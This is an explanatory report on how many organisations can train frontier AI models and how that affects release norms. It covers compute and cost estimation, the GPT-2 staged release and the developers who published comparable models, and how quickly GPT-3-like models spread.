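# How many organisations can train frontier AI models, and what that means for release norms

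## The question and the terms it needs

Training an AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini takes so much computing hardware that few organisations attempt it. Five American companies, called the incumbents here, have trained models at or near the best of their time: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Chinese companies, start-ups and open research groups train large models too, and some are not far behind. The number of developers matters because each one that finishes a powerful model has to decide who may use it and under what conditions. A cautious decision protects less if another developer releases the same capability a few months later. Whether developers need shared rules for release, and whether they can agree on them, depends in part on how many developers there are.

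The argument linking the number of organisations that can train frontier models to release norms goes back at least to a meeting on 14 October 2020. Researchers from OpenAI, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and other universities met to discuss GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had unveiled that July, which was over a hundred times the size of its predecessor. Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021) summarised the discussion in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*. Participants thought a leading developer might have only six to nine months before others reproduced its results, and that ordinary technical progress would keep making this easier. They concluded that leading developers should set norms for later developers to follow, and do so while few actors had such models. Lynch (2021) described the same meeting for the Stanford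 institute in *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI*, and wrote of "only a short window of opportunity".

The six to nine months were an estimate from people in a room. The meeting ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it, so the estimate comes without a name. The argument built on it has four premises, and a different kind of evidence bears on each:

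1. *Few organisations can train such models now.* Counts of developers and measures of market concentration can confirm or refute this.
2. *More will be able to later.* This turns on what a training run costs, which new organisations have actually started, how many months they trail the leaders, and how many developers economists' models expect the market to support.
3. *Norms are easier to set among few.* Game theorists have models of the problem, and there is a record of what AI developers have and have not agreed on.
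4. *Norms set early bind those who come later.* Only history can test this, by way of what developers that arrived after 2020 did with the release practices they found.

These premises are partly in tension. If agreement is hard among many developers, and many are coming, then a norm set by a handful has to survive the same growth in numbers that would have prevented anyone from setting it later. It might survive, because keeping up a practice may be easier than inventing one, and by then customers or governments may expect it. But a newcomer had no part in setting the norm and may gain by breaking it. In Lynch's account, the participants claimed only that early developers set norms that others "may follow".

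The phrase "such models" is also ambiguous, because it could mean models as good as GPT-3 or models that compete for the lead. Suppose a rival reproduces GPT-3 nine months after its release, while OpenAI works on something larger. The rival is a follower, a developer that reaches a capability after the leaders have, and the nine months are its lag. The workshop's estimate was about this kind of lag. The number of organisations that can train a model as good as GPT-3 can rise every year while the number that can compete for the lead stays at three or four, or falls.

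### What training involves

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. To train a model, developers collect a huge body of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. A forward pass through the network produces the prediction. A backward pass works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the training program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. During this stage, called pretraining, the network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and much else from trillions of tokens. Post-training follows, usually with less data, and can use example answers for the network to imitate, human ratings of its replies, and problems whose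 solutions a program can check.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations all this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The European Union uses the quantity in its AI Act, so the European Commission (2025) has published instructions for estimating it. For a large "dense" language model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the approximation is

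C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter and token on the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and four on the backward pass. The Commission works this through for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens: 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 is about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

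Someone who knows the hardware but not the model can instead estimate the training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reached in practice. One of the Commission's example models took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At half the peak speed, that makes about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP at the same rate would take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for a little over three weeks.

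The Commission's official count of training compute must include what developers use to generate private synthetic text for training, even samples they discard. Developers need not include evaluations, exploratory research or failed experiments. Those belong to R&D compute, which covers experiments and discarded runs rather than the final run that produces the released model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, also separates the two in its estimates for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The Commission's count excludes the compute used for the parent model in distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer that distils can therefore report a low figure for a capability that another developer first reached at great expense.

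### Access and release norms

Training produces a file of parameters, called weights, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose file anyone can download. Many developers keep the file to themselves and sell access through an API (application programming interface). A customer's software sends a request, the model runs on the developer's servers, and only the output comes back. The developer can then log requests, filter them, limit their number or cut a customer off. It can do none of this once the weights are on other people's machines, where users can also disable the safety controls. In a restricted release, the developer gives the model, or its most dangerous functions, only to users it has vetted.

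*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options in six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted (people use the model through a website or app), API, downloadable, and fully open, where the developer publishes training data and code along with the weights. More open releases make it easier for outsiders to study and audit the model, but give the developer less control over misuse. Developers can vet users at several of these levels, though vetting is unreliable for downloads because an approved user can pass the file on. Staged release fits the list less neatly because it describes a timetable, in which the developer releases the model in steps, each to more people or of a stronger version, with time for study in between. The timetable can fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, planning to release the weights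 later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

Also in 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, split release into four questions.

- *What?* A developer can give direct access to a model, by running tests on an outsider's behalf, through an API, or by handing over the weights. Or it can supply the means to build another one: a paper, code, data, computing time. A detailed enough paper could in theory amount to releasing the model to anyone rich enough to follow it. In practice papers fall short of that.
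- *To whom?* The circle can widen from colleagues the developer trusts, to applicants it approves, to the general public.
- *When?* This depends on the model itself, for example on its results in safety tests, and on conditions outside: how much time has passed, and what other models exist.
- *How?* Release goes on after the first day. Users need a way to report faults, and the developer should tell them when it changes or withdraws the model.

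The number of developers enters through the timing, because holding a model back does less good once a comparable one is public.

Liang and colleagues considered only access for researchers, but their four questions also apply to products for the public. A release norm is a shared expectation among developers about what to release, to whom, when and after which tests. One company's policy, however strict, becomes a norm only when developers expect it of each other. Liang and colleagues focused more on how the community should decide than on any particular policy, and proposed a review board for this purpose.

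They also recorded that developers disagreed about release. EleutherAI, Meta and the BigScience project favoured broadly open release. OpenAI argued for staged release and offered the public an API, Microsoft offered one to selected academics, and Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models. These seven organisations had rather different purposes and no common practice, so a small field does not produce a norm by itself, though it may affect how likely one is.

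### Three meanings of "large model"

How many organisations train large models depends heavily on what "large" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

- *Above a fixed amount of training compute.* The AI Act's threshold for models with "systemic risk" is 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a lower one, 10^23 FLOP, as part of the test for whether a model counts as general-purpose at all.
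- *Near the current best in capability*, as benchmarks or tests of dangerous abilities measure it.
- *At the current largest scale of compute.* A frontier training run in this sense uses about as much computation as the largest known runs of its time. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten by training compute when it came out. For its projections in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch counts models as near the largest run if they used more than a tenth of its compute.

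Thinking Machines is a case where the answers differ. Mira Murati's start-up is a neolab, a recent research-first company that raised large sums before it had a product. In July 2026 it released its first foundation model, Inkling, with open weights. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company trained Inkling from the ground up, though the last phase of training used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Thinking Machines says Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for any one token, and was pretrained on 45 trillion tokens. Inkling is a "mixture of experts", a network that sends each token through only a few of its parts, so the formula uses the active parameters. This gives 6 × 41 × 10^9 × 45 × 10^12, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

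By the fixed threshold, Thinking Machines is a new entrant, an organisation outside the incumbents that has begun to train large models. This rests on a rough estimate that did not come from the company. The estimate exceeds the threshold by only about a tenth, and the Commission tolerates an error of 30 per cent in such estimates. Post-training would raise the total somewhat.

Inkling does not qualify as a frontier model by capability, at least on the harder tests. Thinking Machines published its scores beside those of its rivals. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Inkling scored 29.7 per cent without tools and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 53.3. On SWE-bench Pro, which consists of software engineering tasks, Inkling scored 54.3 per cent and Fable 5 scored 80.0. The gap is much smaller on the competition mathematics of AIME 2026, where Inkling scored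 97.1 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9, but every strong model gets almost full marks on that test, so it is a poor measure of which model is ahead. In its tests for loss of control, the company found Inkling "materially below frontier capabilities". Willison (2026) noted in *Inkling* that the company did not present the model as the strongest available, open or closed.

Inkling is even further from the frontier when measured by training compute. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used over 10^26 FLOP. Inkling came out 17 months later and used at most about a ninth as much compute as Grok-3. Epoch estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year. If that pace held, the largest run in July 2026 used about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, and Inkling used little more than 1 per cent of that.

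A model can also be near the top in capability without being obviously enormous. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, came close to the frontier models of its day on popular benchmarks. R1 activated only 37 billion parameters at a time, fewer than Inkling. The paper also reports that a much bigger Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters in total, came second to Claude Fable 5 on one test of office work.

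These meanings give increasingly different counts over time. The number of models above a fixed compute threshold can only rise, because compute gets cheaper and models already above the threshold stay there, whereas the number close to the largest run may hardly change. In Epoch's median projection, 235 notable models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, but only 11 are within a factor of ten of that year's largest run. A norm about a known danger, such as help with a particular kind of cyberattack, has to cover every developer whose models are capable enough to pose it, and in a few years there could be many such developers. The few developers training the largest models will probably be the first to encounter abilities that no model has shown before, so a norm among them would cover most cases of that kind.

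### Measuring concentration

A count of developers treats a giant and a newcomer alike. Economists who want to take size into account use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

with each share s in per cent. If three developers hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Three equal firms would give about 3,333, a single monopolist 10,000, and a crowd of tiny firms something close to zero. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* puts the line for a highly concentrated market at 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated, here about 2.6.

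The HHI can differ for the same companies depending on whether their shares are measured by revenue, users or computing hardware. Because the index squares each share, small firms barely affect it. If a fourth developer takes one percentage point from the smallest of the three, the HHI falls from 3,800 to 3,762. A merger authority can reasonably ignore a firm that small, but developers trying to agree on release norms cannot, because the firm can publish the weights of a capable model however little it sells.

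## Two early cases: GPT-2 and GPT-3

In August 2019 two graduate students with no product to sell published the weights of a language model roughly as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI had been holding back since February. OpenAI had hoped that anyone able to build a similar model would wait while it released GPT-2 in steps, and several developers did. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation at Oxford, draws on interviews with people on both sides and gives an unusually good record of why some held back and others did not.

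### How OpenAI released GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained versions with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters. It published only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. In May it announced that the larger versions would follow in a staged release. By late August only the largest was still private, and OpenAI released it on 5 November.

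OpenAI's staff were not sure that GPT-2 was dangerous. A senior employee told Shevlane that withholding it was partly symbolic. He thought progress was fast and that developers who did not change their publication habits while the idea still seemed like a joke would be unprepared when it became serious. OpenAI also wanted to frame the discussion before Google, which it expected to publish as usual. In January, Google researchers had listed writing long, realistic articles as a possible use of a related design.

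Many researchers found the caution odd, because GPT-2 used ordinary methods and beat earlier models by only a small margin on a standard test of text prediction. Shevlane argues that because AI research advances in small steps across many papers, it is generally hard to identify the one model that first creates a danger, and a developer that names its own model sounds boastful.

### Who waited and who did not

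Eight other groups in Shevlane's account trained, or tried to train, comparable models before OpenAI released the full GPT-2.

| Developer | Model (2019) | What it did before November |
|---|---|---|
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Grover, May | Published training code and smaller versions; gave the largest to researchers who asked, then to everyone in September |
| Hugging Face | Its own GPT-2, by May | Released nothing bigger than OpenAI had |
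| Connor Leahy, a student in Germany | Attempted copy of the largest GPT-2, June | Announced a release, then called it off |
| Facebook and Harvard researchers | 1.4 billion parameters, June | Did not release the model |
| AI21 Labs | A GPT-2-like model | Followed OpenAI's schedule |
| Nvidia | Megatron, 8.3 billion parameters, August | Published the code without the weights |
| Two students at Brown University | OpenGPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters, August | Published the weights |
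| Salesforce | CTRL, 1.6 billion parameters, September | Published the weights |

Three of the eight therefore published full-size weights before OpenAI did. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model like the largest GPT-2. The Brown students released theirs just over six months after OpenAI's announcement.

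AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, is the most interesting of those that waited, because it did not share OpenAI's worry. It wrote that people overemphasised the risk of fake news relative to the benefits of better writing tools, and it doubted that anyone could suppress the technology. It still followed OpenAI's schedule, out of "respect for our colleagues who have thought hard about these issues". When a developer follows a practice it thinks is mistaken, that is good evidence that a norm exists. But AI21 promised to follow only "for now", and it gave up little by complying, because the wait was short and a company that went on to sell access to its models had little reason to give the weights away.

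Other developers had practical reasons for not releasing their models. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that releasing a large model would have been unfair to OpenAI, from which the company had borrowed so much. The employee also expected OpenAI to release it soon anyway. Nvidia wanted to avoid bad press, according to the senior OpenAI employee. Publishing code without weights also suited Nvidia's business, since anyone who wanted such a model had to train one, which could increase demand for its chips.

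Leahy's case shows how much persuasion it could take to stop one person from releasing a model. He had seen OpenAI's caution as corporate greed, and the mystery around GPT-2 made him more eager to copy it. After he announced his plan, OpenAI's head of policy called him and explained the possible misuses in detail. Leahy found this informative but still leaned towards release. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, told him that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that its staged release was practice for later systems that might do a lot. Leahy did not want to become known as the first person to break the norm, so he kept his model private. It turned out to be much worse than the original, so his decision prevented little misuse.

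OpenAI could telephone one student, but not everyone who might publish such a model, and universities have little power to stop their researchers from doing so. At one large machine learning conference in 2020, researchers from nearly 500 organisations presented papers, and over half the papers came solely from academic institutions. Companies can block a release through internal review, and they employ policy staff, lawyers and press officers who worry about the consequences. Even among companies, agreement was limited. In March 2019, guests at a dinner held by OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many AI developers among its members, disagreed about whether developers should check research for malicious uses before publishing it.

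Some restraint continued after the GPT-2 release ended. Google withheld the weights of a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot in January 2020, citing safety and bias, and Microsoft did not share its 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG in February. An OpenAI employee attributed Microsoft's decision to concern about generated text. Shevlane could not interview the people who made these decisions, so it is hard to tell how much the companies were influenced by OpenAI's example and how much they just wanted to keep valuable models to themselves.

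### What ended the restraint

Copying GPT-2 was cheap. Shevlane estimates that the computing cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000, and Google was willing to cover it. Grover, CTRL, Leahy's model and the Brown students' model all ran on Google's cloud service. Leahy had given up because his free allocation of Google's AI chips had too little memory. When he told Google's team what he had been trying to build, they offered him a much bigger machine. He later valued the computing he used at about $43,000. The Brown students used about $500,000 worth, most of it wasted on training ten variants, the first of which was the best. One of the students thought a patient person could copy GPT-2 for under $10,000.

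According to that student, Google wanted papers that showed off its chips, which for a while were much easier than Nvidia's to use for such models. Its cloud team asked the students to release their model quietly, to avoid headlines about Google handing out dangerous computing power. One part of Google was paying for copies of GPT-2, and a few months later another part withheld its own chatbot. A company that sells computing power benefits when more organisations train large models, whatever its own researchers think about release.

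Researchers also sincerely disagreed about whether releasing or withholding these models was safer. Grover's lead author thought withholding them was the biggest danger, because researchers would then have no defence ready when someone malicious built one. His team also trained models to detect machine-written news, and he thought these gave enough protection. Salesforce likewise argued that researchers needed the tools to combat misuse, and that self-regulation by scientists was not enough of a safeguard. It consulted the Partnership on AI before releasing CTRL. Neither Salesforce nor the Grover team discussed its release with OpenAI beforehand. The Brown students emailed some of the GPT-2 researchers for technical advice but got no reply.

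Once one full-size model was public, the other developers had less reason to wait. The Grover team released its largest model in September, saying that similar ones were already available. The senior OpenAI employee admitted that the spread of such models contributed to OpenAI's decision to release its own in November. By then OpenAI had also looked on public platforms for the machine-written disinformation it had feared, and had not found that it had become a problem.

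Two students, a university team working with a non-profit institute, and a software company undercut OpenAI's release schedule. None of them was competing with OpenAI to build the most powerful model. Few groups had built a model like GPT-2, but many could have, and the number of groups able to build one determined how long OpenAI's restraint could work.

### How long GPT-3 stayed ahead

Far fewer organisations could copy GPT-3. OpenAI published a paper about it in May 2020 but did not release the weights, and in June it began giving outsiders access through an API. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier used public records and answers from about 30 experts to study how similar models had spread. He estimated that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90 per cent interval of $5 million to $33 million.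 That is hundreds of times the cost of a GPT-2 copy.

Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was dense, was trained to predict the next piece of text, and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train. GPT-3 took about three times that. He studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3, and seven met the definition. The other two, PanGu-α from China and GPT-NeoX-20B from the volunteer collective EleutherAI, were weaker, but he included them because they looked like failed attempts to match GPT-3.

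He found that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. It took 23 months, until May 2022, for a model as good as GPT-3 to become available to people outside the company that built it, when Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate replication.

Gopher fits the October 2020 workshop's estimate of six to nine months well, but hardly anyone could have known this at the time because DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021. Naver, a South Korean internet company, was the first to announce a GPT-3-like model, in May 2021. People who wanted to run such a model on their own computers had to wait until about two years after GPT-3.

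The 23-month lag assumes that OPT-175B counts as a replication of GPT-3, and if it does not, the lag was longer. OPT-175B's accuracy averaged about 2 per cent below GPT-3's over 14 benchmarks, which was Cottier's limit for calling two models equally good, though he described that limit as somewhat arbitrary. Meta gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, but Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands could qualify. In reply to doubts about whether the replication had succeeded at all, Cottier wrote that he should probably flag the point clearly, and that he had missed some evidence while the nearly finished report was waiting for publication.

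In the meantime, the number of developers stayed small. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model of those two years came from a company with machine learning expertise and over $10 million, working either alone or with academics or a state body. He knew of none that academics, very small companies or government laboratories had built on their own.

### What slowed the imitators and what helped them

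Cottier ranked access to compute as the main obstacle, followed by expertise. In his model of an average project, total spending on compute was 16 times spending on salaries, with an interval of 3 to 81 times. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3 cost even less than salaries. EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 but stopped at a model with 20 billion parameters because it could not get enough chips.

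Money and skill can partly replace each other. An organisation with about $2 million for computing would have needed people and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had, because its budget would have covered hardly any mistakes. With about $10 million, it could have managed with around four people who had two years' full-time experience between them. Imitation also became cheaper over time. Cottier estimated that OPT-175B cost Meta $6 million in computing, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, compared with $49 million for GPT-3. Meta had better chips, and by then much of the software and know-how was public.

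Three things helped imitators most, in his ranking:

1. *Publicity about what GPT-3 could do.* OpenAI had kept the paper deliberately dull, and for seven weeks few people outside the field noticed it. Interest jumped in July 2020, when early users of the API posted examples of GPT-3 writing software. So the API kept the weights under OpenAI's control while its users advertised the model to everyone who might want to copy it.
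2. *Sponsored compute.* CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to test its hardware, gave EleutherAI free computing. French research agencies gave €3 million for BLOOM, a model by the international BigScience project.
3. *Open software for training very large models.* An important example is Nvidia's Megatron code, which Nvidia had published in 2019 while withholding the weights of its GPT-2-like model. Meta, AI21, EleutherAI and BigScience all built on it later. The restraint of 2019 had mostly concerned weights, and left the means of making new ones alone.

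OpenAI's leading rivals, Google and DeepMind, needed much less help. They already had the engineers, data and hardware, and in Cottier's view lacked only confidence that such a large language model would be worth the expense, which GPT-3's success gave them. He guessed that this sped up their own work by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. Withholding the weights therefore did little to slow these rivals, but it probably delayed people who could not afford to train such a model themselves.

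He also estimated what imitators gained from particular publications, or lost for want of them:

- *Hyperparameters*, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. OpenAI published GPT-3's. Full disclosure saved an imitator about 8 per cent of its total computing cost (90 per cent interval: 1 to 20 per cent).
- *Training code.* The lack of it delayed EleutherAI by two months (one to six months) and Meta by two weeks (one to six weeks).
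- *Training data.* The lack of large datasets, and of code to prepare them, delayed EleutherAI by four weeks (one to ten weeks).
- *Better methods.* In 2022 DeepMind published a finding about how to divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. Anyone who applied it could match GPT-3 with about a third of the compute.

By these numbers, one good idea in a paper helped an imitator far more than a complete list of settings. OpenAI and DeepMind could each limit this help by publishing late, without needing an agreement. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months sooner and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months sooner. Both companies seemed to have delayed partly to postpone wide access, and he expected the leading developers to publish less in future.

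The 8 per cent, for example, began with his own first guess that the search for hyperparameters makes up 35 per cent of a project's computing cost. A researcher who had trained large models told him it was perhaps 10 per cent. He gave the researcher's view three times the weight of his own, which made 16 per cent, and halved the result because imitators could have started from other published settings. The calculation is open and easy to criticise, but the interval around it expresses one person's uncertainty and does not come from a sample of projects. The study gives the time EleutherAI saved by copying GPT-3's settings as one month in one place and two weeks in another.

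Many of Cottier's estimates span a factor of ten, and he warned that he often generalised from a few cases in one narrow domain. All nine models are large text predictors from a period of about two years, so they are weak evidence about image generators or game-playing systems. Each of the two headline lags is a single observation, affected by circumstances particular to that case. He could also count only models that became known. DeepMind kept Gopher secret for a year, and other developers may have had similar models that they never announced. His ranking of the obstacles is more reliable than his numbers, because his estimate for compute was so much larger than those for the other costs.

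### Reactive openness

OpenAI, Google and DeepMind kept their best models closed, and other developers released theirs in response. Cottier described this as a reactive push for openness, citing EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, Meta's OPT-175B and BigScience's BLOOM, all from 2022. Meta's researchers complained that restricted access prevented others from studying how large models work and from reducing their bias and toxicity. BigScience said it was releasing BLOOM to change a situation in which only a few industrial laboratories had full access to large models. EleutherAI also wanted to help independent researchers study the safety of these models.

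These are the developers' own explanations, and open release has other attractions, such as prestige and help in recruiting researchers. However, the timing is consistent with their explanations, as is the earlier case of the student who found GPT-2 more tempting because OpenAI had withheld it. Leahy, who had kept his copy of GPT-2 private to support the norm, later co-founded EleutherAI to replicate GPT-3.

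This complicates the idea that early developers can set norms for later ones. AI21 and the Chinese company Inspur followed OpenAI in offering their models, Jurassic-1 and Yuan 1.0, through APIs in 2021, and both could profit by selling access. Developers that did not make money this way reacted against the practice, and one such developer is enough to undermine the norm if it has the money to train a comparable model. Cottier estimated that once OPT-175B and BLOOM were released, hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and skill to run a GPT-3-like model independently, while only a handful of organisations had ever trained one. Running BLOOM for a day to produce 150 million words cost about $240 in computing, compared with $4,000 for the same amount from OpenAI's API.

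### Two attempts at common rules in 2022

OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (June 2022) is a joint statement with AI21 and Cohere, a Canadian developer. All three companies sold access to language models. The statement asks developers to prohibit harmful uses such as spam and fraud, and to enforce the prohibition, for instance by filtering content, limiting the rate of requests or approving applications before they go live. It also asks them to evaluate their models thoroughly, document known weaknesses, consult people of varied backgrounds, treat the workers who review model outputs with respect, and publish what they learn about misuse.

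OpenAI reported in *Language model safety and misuse* that misuse of its API often took different forms from those the company had feared most.

The three companies hoped that their principles would be useful whatever a developer's release strategy, but several of the measures, such as rate limits, require an API. The statement also does not specify which models a developer should withhold, or for how long, which was the question OpenAI had raised with GPT-2. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft expressed support but made no specific commitments. Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which had all backed open release that year, were not among the listed supporters. The three companies had agreed on how to run an API, where their commercial interests were already aligned.

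They described the principles as preliminary, expected them to change significantly and promised updates. In August 2026, OpenAI's page still carried the 2022 text.

A few weeks before the joint statement, Liang and colleagues at Stanford explained how their proposed review board would work. A developer would describe a model and the research it wanted. An outside researcher would then submit a two- or three-page application stating what kind of access they needed, why they needed it and how they would manage the risks. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, would review the application and recommend whether to grant it. Liang and colleagues expected norms to grow out of many decisions about particular people and models, much as case law does, without anyone having to agree on a general policy first.

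Developers would have made the final decision, and the only pressure to follow the board's recommendation would have been that others could see when they went against it. A developer that preferred to publish its weights, or to show its model to nobody, could have stayed away. Percy Liang, the proposal's first author, welcomed the companies' joint practices in June and called for more people from universities, industry and civil society to help work out detailed norms. The board seems never to have been set up.

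## What a frontier training run costs and who can pay

A frontier training run today costs far more than the roughly $10 million it would have taken to reproduce GPT-3 in 2022. How much more depends on whether one counts the rent for the chips during the final run, the price of buying them, or everything the developer spent on the way to that run. These figures can differ twentyfold for a single model. Much of the disagreement about whether newcomers can afford to train large models comes from people counting different costs.

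### How to estimate the cost

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so outsiders estimate it from the hardware used. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) did this in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* for 45 models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released.

Their preferred method treats chips as an asset that loses value. They look up what the chips, servers and network cost, reduce that sum according to the age of the hardware, and charge the run for the value lost while it lasted:

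cost ≈ value per chip at the start × depreciation rate × chip-hours + energy

Newer chips do more work for the same money, so Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value a year. A three-month run then uses up about 8 per cent of the hardware's value at the start of training, which is why the estimated cost of a run is so much lower than the purchase price. The hardware for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost about $800 million to buy, but the final run cost only $40 million by this method, including energy.

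A simpler method multiplies the chip-hours by a cloud company's hourly price. Its estimates were about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues think it overstates what most leading developers pay, because those developers own their chips or negotiate private deals.

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the whole project for four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, counting experiments and staff. Researchers and engineers accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the total if their company shares are included, and energy for only 2 to 6 per cent. The staff figures involve a lot of guessing. OpenAI listed 284 contributors to GPT-4, and Cottier and colleagues assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their time on it and earned $330,000 a year.

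By this count, the hardware for developing GPT-3, including experiments, cost $4 million. In 2022 Cottier had estimated GPT-3's computing cost at $49 million, also including experiments. Comparing one author's figure for one model with another author's figure for the next therefore makes little sense. Even within the 2024 study, each estimate is accurate only to within a factor of three or four, or five for models that Google trained on its own chips, which have no market price because Google has never sold them.

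The growth rate is more certain. The cost of a frontier run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (95 per cent interval 2.0 to 3.1), and the rental method gave a factor of 2.6. Cottier and colleagues concluded that the largest run would cost over $1 billion by 2027.

### Newer figures

Cost figures for single frontier runs in 2025 and 2026 are still modelled. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database, calculated by the write-off method. By July 2026 that cost had reached hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of GPT-4. This is a doubling each year, slower than the earlier trend. More expensive runs may exist, because the database has cost estimates for only some models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts or dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive models, according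 to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a much faster rise of 3.5-fold a year but doesn't explain the method. The figure is close to the growth in training compute (5-fold a year) divided by the growth in chip performance per dollar (1.49-fold a year). Starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, 2.4-fold annual growth gives about $740 million in July 2026, while 3.5-fold growth gives $2.6 billion.

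Satoshi Matsuoka, of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, gives an estimate between these. His scenario analysis, *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026), puts a frontier run at about $1.5 billion in 2026. He expects it to cost $18 billion by 2030, or $38 billion if the current shortage of memory chips lasts. This assumes that the compute in frontier runs grows 2.5-fold a year, half the rate Epoch has measured since 2020, so the 2030 figures would be much higher if the old pace continued.

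Companies have disclosed their total spending. Anthropic, which filed a prospectus in 2026 for a planned public share sale, spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). That was three times as much as in 2024 and more than half of its operating expenses. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic does not divide this between training and research. Tom's Hardware subtracted the cost of serving customers and free users, and estimated that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

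### From operations to dollars

The rental method is easy to apply to any model whose training compute is known. The largest known run when Epoch AI last compiled its key figures was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose each chip manages 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak. Then

5 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^12 chip-seconds, or about 350 million chip-hours.

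At $2 an hour this costs about $700 million, and 100,000 chips would take 145 days.

The estimated cost depends heavily on the assumptions. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate the cost of Chinese models by assuming that chips rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and reach 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in pretraining. They assume a lower percentage for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever worked, because the chips spend much of that time generating attempts. Their article gives 5 to 20 per cent for this stage in one place and 1 to 10 per cent in another. The mixed case below uses 10 per cent, which lies in both ranges.

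| Assumptions for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent of peak, $2 an hour | 350 million | $0.7 billion |
| The same at $1.50 an hour | 350 million | $0.5 billion |
| The same at $3 an hour | 350 million | $1.0 billion |
| 15 per cent of peak, $2 an hour | 940 million | $1.9 billion |
| 15 per cent of peak, $3 an hour | 940 million | $2.8 billion |
| Half the operations in reinforcement learning at 10 per cent of peak, the rest at 40, $2 an hour | 880 million | $1.8 billion |

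So the same number of operations can cost $0.5 billion or $2.8 billion, and that range doesn't include any uncertainty about the number of operations. Rents also rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which would raise a cost of $700 million to about $900 million.

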